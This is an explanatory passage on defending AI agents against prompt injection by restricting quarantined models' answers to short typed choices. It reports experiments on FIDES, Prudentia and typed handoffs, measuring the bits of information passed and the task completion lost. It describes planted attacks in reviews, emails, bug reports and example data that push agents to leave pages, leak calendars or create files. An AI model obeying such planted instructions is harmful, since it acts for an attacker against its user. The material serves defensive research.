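Suppose a bug is in one of 2,000 files and the quarantined model can report only which of ten kinds of bug it is. The planner opens the right file at most 0.5% of the time (10/2,000), even if the quarantined model has found the faulty line.

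The planner can do much better by asking several questions. It can divide its list of files into ten groups of 200 and ask which group contains the bug. It then does the same with ten groups of 20 from that group, and with ten pairs from the chosen 20, and finally asks which file in the pair has the bug. Its maximum success rate rises from 0.5% after one answer to 5% after two, 50% after three and 100% after four. Together the four answers carry log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits.

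A dishonest reporter can use one ten-way answer to send the planner to any of ten files, and all four answers to send it to any of 2,000. Each additional bit doubles both the upper limit on the planner's success and the number of places an attacker can send it to.

### Three agents with typed handoffs

Jacob and colleagues measured the loss by building two versions of each of three agents, one with no defence and one with the typed handoffs described earlier.

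| Agent | Model | Test | Completed, no defence | Completed, defended | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 500 requests | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 100 meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 180 bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent searched a simulated store of about 1.2 million products for one that matched a request. In the defended version, the planner received two median scores instead of the reviews' text. The attacker added a false alert to one review, claiming that the product was a banned substance and that the agent must leave the page.

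The calendar agent arranged meetings by email between pairs of simulated people, each with 10 to 30 events in their week, and the attacker replied asking for the user's whole calendar. The bug-fixing agent worked on real bug reports from public software projects, and the attacker told it to create an unrelated file.

The gains in the first two rows amount to three purchases and one meeting, too few to show that the defence helped. In the third row, the defence reduced the number of bugs the agent fixed by about a third, from 123 to 81.

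The shopping and calendar planners could still get what they needed. The shopping planner read the rest of the product's page directly and needed only an overall judgement from the reviews. The calendar planner needed the other person's free times, which a list of slots can express completely. But a bug report often explains what the program should do and what it does instead, and the handoff had no field for either. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the absence of this kind of context, which real reports give in ordinary language.

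The handoff could probably carry enough bits. With five regions it could hold about 182, and choosing one of 4,000 files takes only 12. But the privileged agent could learn where to look and still not know what correct code would do there, and adding a few more categories of bug wouldn't provide that information. The researchers also tested designs extensively on a separate set of bugs before settling on this handoff, so a first attempt at a schema for a new task might lose more capability.

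The attack figures leave out text that merely misleads the agent, which Jacob and colleagues don't count as prompt injection. For example, a seller who writes most of a product's reviews can still set both medians.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Bug fixing is data-dependent, meaning that the right sequence of actions depends on the bug report. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by whether they are data-dependent, then tested FIDES on them. The policy in these tests blocks most consequential actions once the planner has read an untrusted tool result, but it allows some messages that reveal nothing private.

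The table shows how many tasks agents using OpenAI's o1 model completed when there was no attack. The basic agent's model reads every tool result, whereas FIDES hides untrusted results in variables.

| Tasks | Share that are data-dependent | Basic agent, no policy | Basic agent, with policy | FIDES, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
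| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |

Compared with the basic agent without a policy, FIDES lost 5.5 points on office work, 14 on travel, 33.3 on Slack and 40 on banking. The loss grew with the share of data-dependent tasks. FIDES completed 56.2% of banking tasks, the same as the share that are data-independent, and 54.3% of Slack tasks, of which 57.1% are data-independent.

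This close match is partly a coincidence. AgentDojo counts some data-dependent tasks, such as paying a bill whose details the agent can't see, as completed if the agent does nothing. FIDES also failed some data-independent tasks.

Most of the loss came from the policy. Without it, FIDES with o1 averaged only 6.3 points less than the basic agent with o1. The older GPT-4o did worse with variables because it sometimes confused their names or read untrusted data it didn't need. With the policy on, GPT-4o completed 41.0% of travel tasks, compared with 68.0% for o1. Better models can recover the loss caused by these mistakes, but they still can't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

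These scores don't measure what short answers from a quarantined model could add. FIDES's design lets a policy endorse a true/false answer or a choice from a list, but its evaluation didn't use this option, as Garby and colleagues point out. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the tested agent because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

For some data-dependent tasks, one bit would be enough. In an example from the FIDES paper, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. A yes/no answer settles whether to create the event, and the details can go into the calendar through a variable the planner never reads. Other tasks need much more information. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which could require almost any action. *Trident*, which passes short answers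 to its planner, completed fewer than half of the tasks in which the content determined the actions.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons with undefended agents are unfair. An agent without a reliable defence needs a person to approve its consequential actions, but most evaluations of FIDES and similar designs allow no approvals. When no agent was allowed approvals, a basic agent using the o3-mini model completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, the paper's extension of FIDES, completed 59.1%. Prudentia's planner knows the security policy and can avoid reading untrusted data when reading it would block a later step.

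Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the tasks each completed) and finished nearly as many tasks. But once the user endorses an email, the planner reads all of it, so no limit in bits applies to the email, and the user has to notice any hidden instruction.

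### Answering without reasoning first

Even when the right option is on the list, a model that has to answer immediately may not find it. Yang and colleagues gave Jev, which answers in a single pass through its network, logs of people joining and leaving projects. Jev always identified what had happened on a particular day, in logs of up to 20,000 tokens, but it was right only 53% to 80% of the time when asked which projects a person belonged to after 16 changes.

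Telling Jev to think step by step made no difference, but Jev answered every question correctly when the researchers removed everyone else's entries from the log. They also tried giving Jev a one-line summary of the person's current projects. Jev used the summary well when it was correct, but when it was out of date, Jev usually repeated the outdated answer even though the log contradicted it.

The same weakness appeared in 738 real decisions, such as sorting bank customers' enquiries and answering medical research questions. The researchers used an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to estimate how much reasoning each decision required. Jev got 97.5% of the decisions right when Qwen could answer in one pass, and 74% of the others. Its accuracy was 99% where Qwen needed fewer than 250 tokens of reasoning and 50% where it needed more than 4,000. The researchers had removed questions that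 Qwen usually got wrong even with reasoning, so Qwen's 99% score on the rest can't be fairly compared with Jev's.

Jev has difficulty because it has no room for intermediate steps. A fixed list doesn't have to impose that limit, since an ordinary model can reason at length before choosing an option. In 2024, though, researchers disagreed about whether restricting a model's output format makes it reason worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam and colleagues reported that accuracy fell when models had to reason inside JSON, a standard data format. The software company .txt attributed the drop to an unfair comparison between the free and restricted conditions.

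In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models on maths, science and logic problems in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it through constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6 points. The models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they could answer freely and then convert the answer to the format. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format, but enforcing formats other than JSON still caused large losses on one of them, GPT-5.4 nano.

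Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that a mask can't by itself reduce the chance of sampling the right answer, provided that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the mask permits the right answer. At each step t, the decoder divides the probability of every permitted token by Z_t, the total probability of all the permitted tokens. For a right answer of T tokens,

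P(right, with mask) = P(right, without mask) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Each Z_t is at most 1, so dividing by these values never lowers the probability of an allowed answer. In the earlier example, where the model favored "Forward", the mask raised the probability of "file" from 0.5% to about 17%, which helped if "file" was the right choice. In a test where models had to join the last letters of several names, masking the final answer while keeping the prompt and reasoning the same raised the accuracy of six models by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

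One result seems to conflict with this proof. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on turning 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. The model got 91.5% right when only the prompt specified the layout, but 48.0% when the decoder enforced it. Nearly all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Every entry had a valid layout in both conditions.

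If the model already followed the layout, though, the mask had little to remove. Nguyen and colleagues' argument then implies that the mask shouldn't have lowered the score by 43.5 points with an identical prompt and layout. A smaller difference between the two conditions, such as spacing or the order of the fields, may have contributed. Either way, both results are consistent with Ray's advice to let the model solve the problem first and apply the restriction afterwards. Putting the model's freely written entries into the required layout kept the full 91.5%.

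Letting the quarantined model reason at length before it chooses doesn't increase how much information it can pass to the planner. The planner still receives one of k values, which carries at most log₂ k bits, as long as the software discards the reasoning and hides how long it took, as described earlier. The model can also try out a solution in an isolated workspace, as the bug-fixing agent's quarantined model does, if only the final choice leaves the workspace.

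Private reasoning can recover some of the lost accuracy, as Yang and colleagues found. On the project logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen's accuracy on questions with at least two changes rose from 77% in one pass to 96% after reasoning. The share of outdated summaries it rejected rose from 74% to 95%. But reasoning takes time and money. Jev answers in about 0.2 seconds, while a reasoning model may need thousands of tokens for a hard decision. A few extra seconds per message hardly matter for the email assistant.

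### Lists without the right option

Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't apply if the right answer isn't on the list, because the mask then sets that answer's probability to zero. If 8% of the office's mail fits none of the email assistant's four options, the assistant can handle at most 92% of the mail correctly. The planner can't identify which messages make up the 8%.

Adding a fifth option, "none of these", raises the cap only from 2 to 2.32 bits, but the model may not choose it. Yang and colleagues gave Jev the option to hand a question to a stronger model when it was unsure. Jev chose this option for 1.6% of the real decisions, and for only 3 of the 40 it would otherwise have got wrong. The right answer was always on the list, so Jev might behave differently when the right answer is missing.

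Training can make models more often use an option to hand questions over. On Kev-4B, an open imitation of Jev, training raised the share of errors handed over from 23% to 47%. A confidence threshold that sent the same share of questions to a stronger model worked slightly better, but setting one requires labelled examples of the task. Neither method caught many of the errors that outdated summaries caused, so an attacker who supplies false information may cause the model to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

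A designer can also lengthen the list. Jev found the right record among 64 candidates as reliably as among two. Going from four options to 64 raises the cap from 2 bits to 6 and means people must check 60 more options for possible harm. That may be worthwhile if the new options are common and harmless, such as more folders for the office's mail.

### Names, descriptions and order

An option usually has a short name and a longer definition, and models sometimes follow the name when the two disagree. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, tested this on 1,200 two-way decisions, such as whether a security alert needs attention. They swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no", so that "yes" meant the condition did not hold, and stated the new meanings in each request. A model that followed the definitions would make the same decision but return the opposite name.

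The swap changed 32.5% of Jev's decisions when the options were named "yes" and "no", but only 2.1% when they were named "0" and "1". For Laya, an open model, the figures were 76.9% and 6.5%. Every answer was on the list, so a program that checks only for valid options would have accepted them all.

Designers can easily give an option a name that differs slightly from its definition. An office might use "ignore" to mean "leave for the weekly review", and the model might apply it to mail that nobody needs to read. Neutral names avoid misleading the model, but they can also remove useful information. On 683 questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%, although the definitions stayed the same.

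Clear names that agree with their definitions are a better default for longer lists. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) found that adding a one-line description to each option raised Jev's accuracy by 10.7 to 25.0 points when the names were vague or invented, but made almost no difference when the names were already clear. Polite wording, capital letters and instructions to adopt a persona changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

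Sun and colleagues' neutral names also show the effect of order, because swapping the definitions of "0" and "1" changes only which definition comes first. On Jev, the swap changed 2.1% of decisions, close to the 1.3% that changed when the researchers repeated a request. On another open model, Open-Jev, the swap changed 3.6% of decisions with "0" and "1" but 26.0% with "A" and "B". A designer should therefore test several names and orders on the model that will make the decisions.

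Improving the names, descriptions and order of the choices doesn't raise the cap, because a trusted party sets them in advance and k stays the same. Labelled examples don't raise it either, and they can improve accuracy more. In Bodner's tests, adding examples similar to the input text raised Jev's accuracy by about 6 to 11 points. When 30% of the examples had plausible but wrong labels, accuracy was 7 points lower than with correct labels.

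If the office takes its examples from strangers' old emails, a hidden instruction in one of them could affect how the model handles other people's messages. Each answer would still carry at most 2 bits, but the sender could influence many answers with a single email. The office can avoid this by using examples its own staff wrote.

### Options written by a trusted model

The limit of k/m assumes that the planner has no information about which actions are likely. If it has that information, the limit is the total probability of the k most likely actions, which can be much higher. A trusted model can take advantage of this by writing the list for each task before the quarantined model answers. The trusted model must not be hostile or have read the untrusted text.

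Suppose a trusted model looks for the bug in the 2,000 files without seeing the report. It can study a clean copy of the code and the project's own record of recent changes, then list the ten files most likely to contain the bug. If the right file is on that list 40% of the time, a quarantined model that reads the report and chooses from the list can help the planner find the file up to 40% of the time. Its answer carries 3.3 bits, the same as the earlier ten-way answer, which could identify the right file only 0.5% of the time when every file was equally likely.

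The trusted model can also make each option, such as one of the bug-fixing agent's three plans, as detailed as the task requires. Better plans could recover some of the lost fixes without giving a dishonest reporter any more choices. But the judge can only pick from the plans it is given, and a planning model that hasn't read the report may not know which behaviour the reporter considers wrong.

The same difficulty affects the banking tasks in which the agent must follow instructions in a file. A trusted model might list payments to the user's regular suppliers, and the quarantined model could then match an ordinary invoice to one of them. If the file asks for a payment to someone new, no option will fit. The agent then has to ask a person to read the file or let the planner see more of it, which gives whoever wrote the file more influence.
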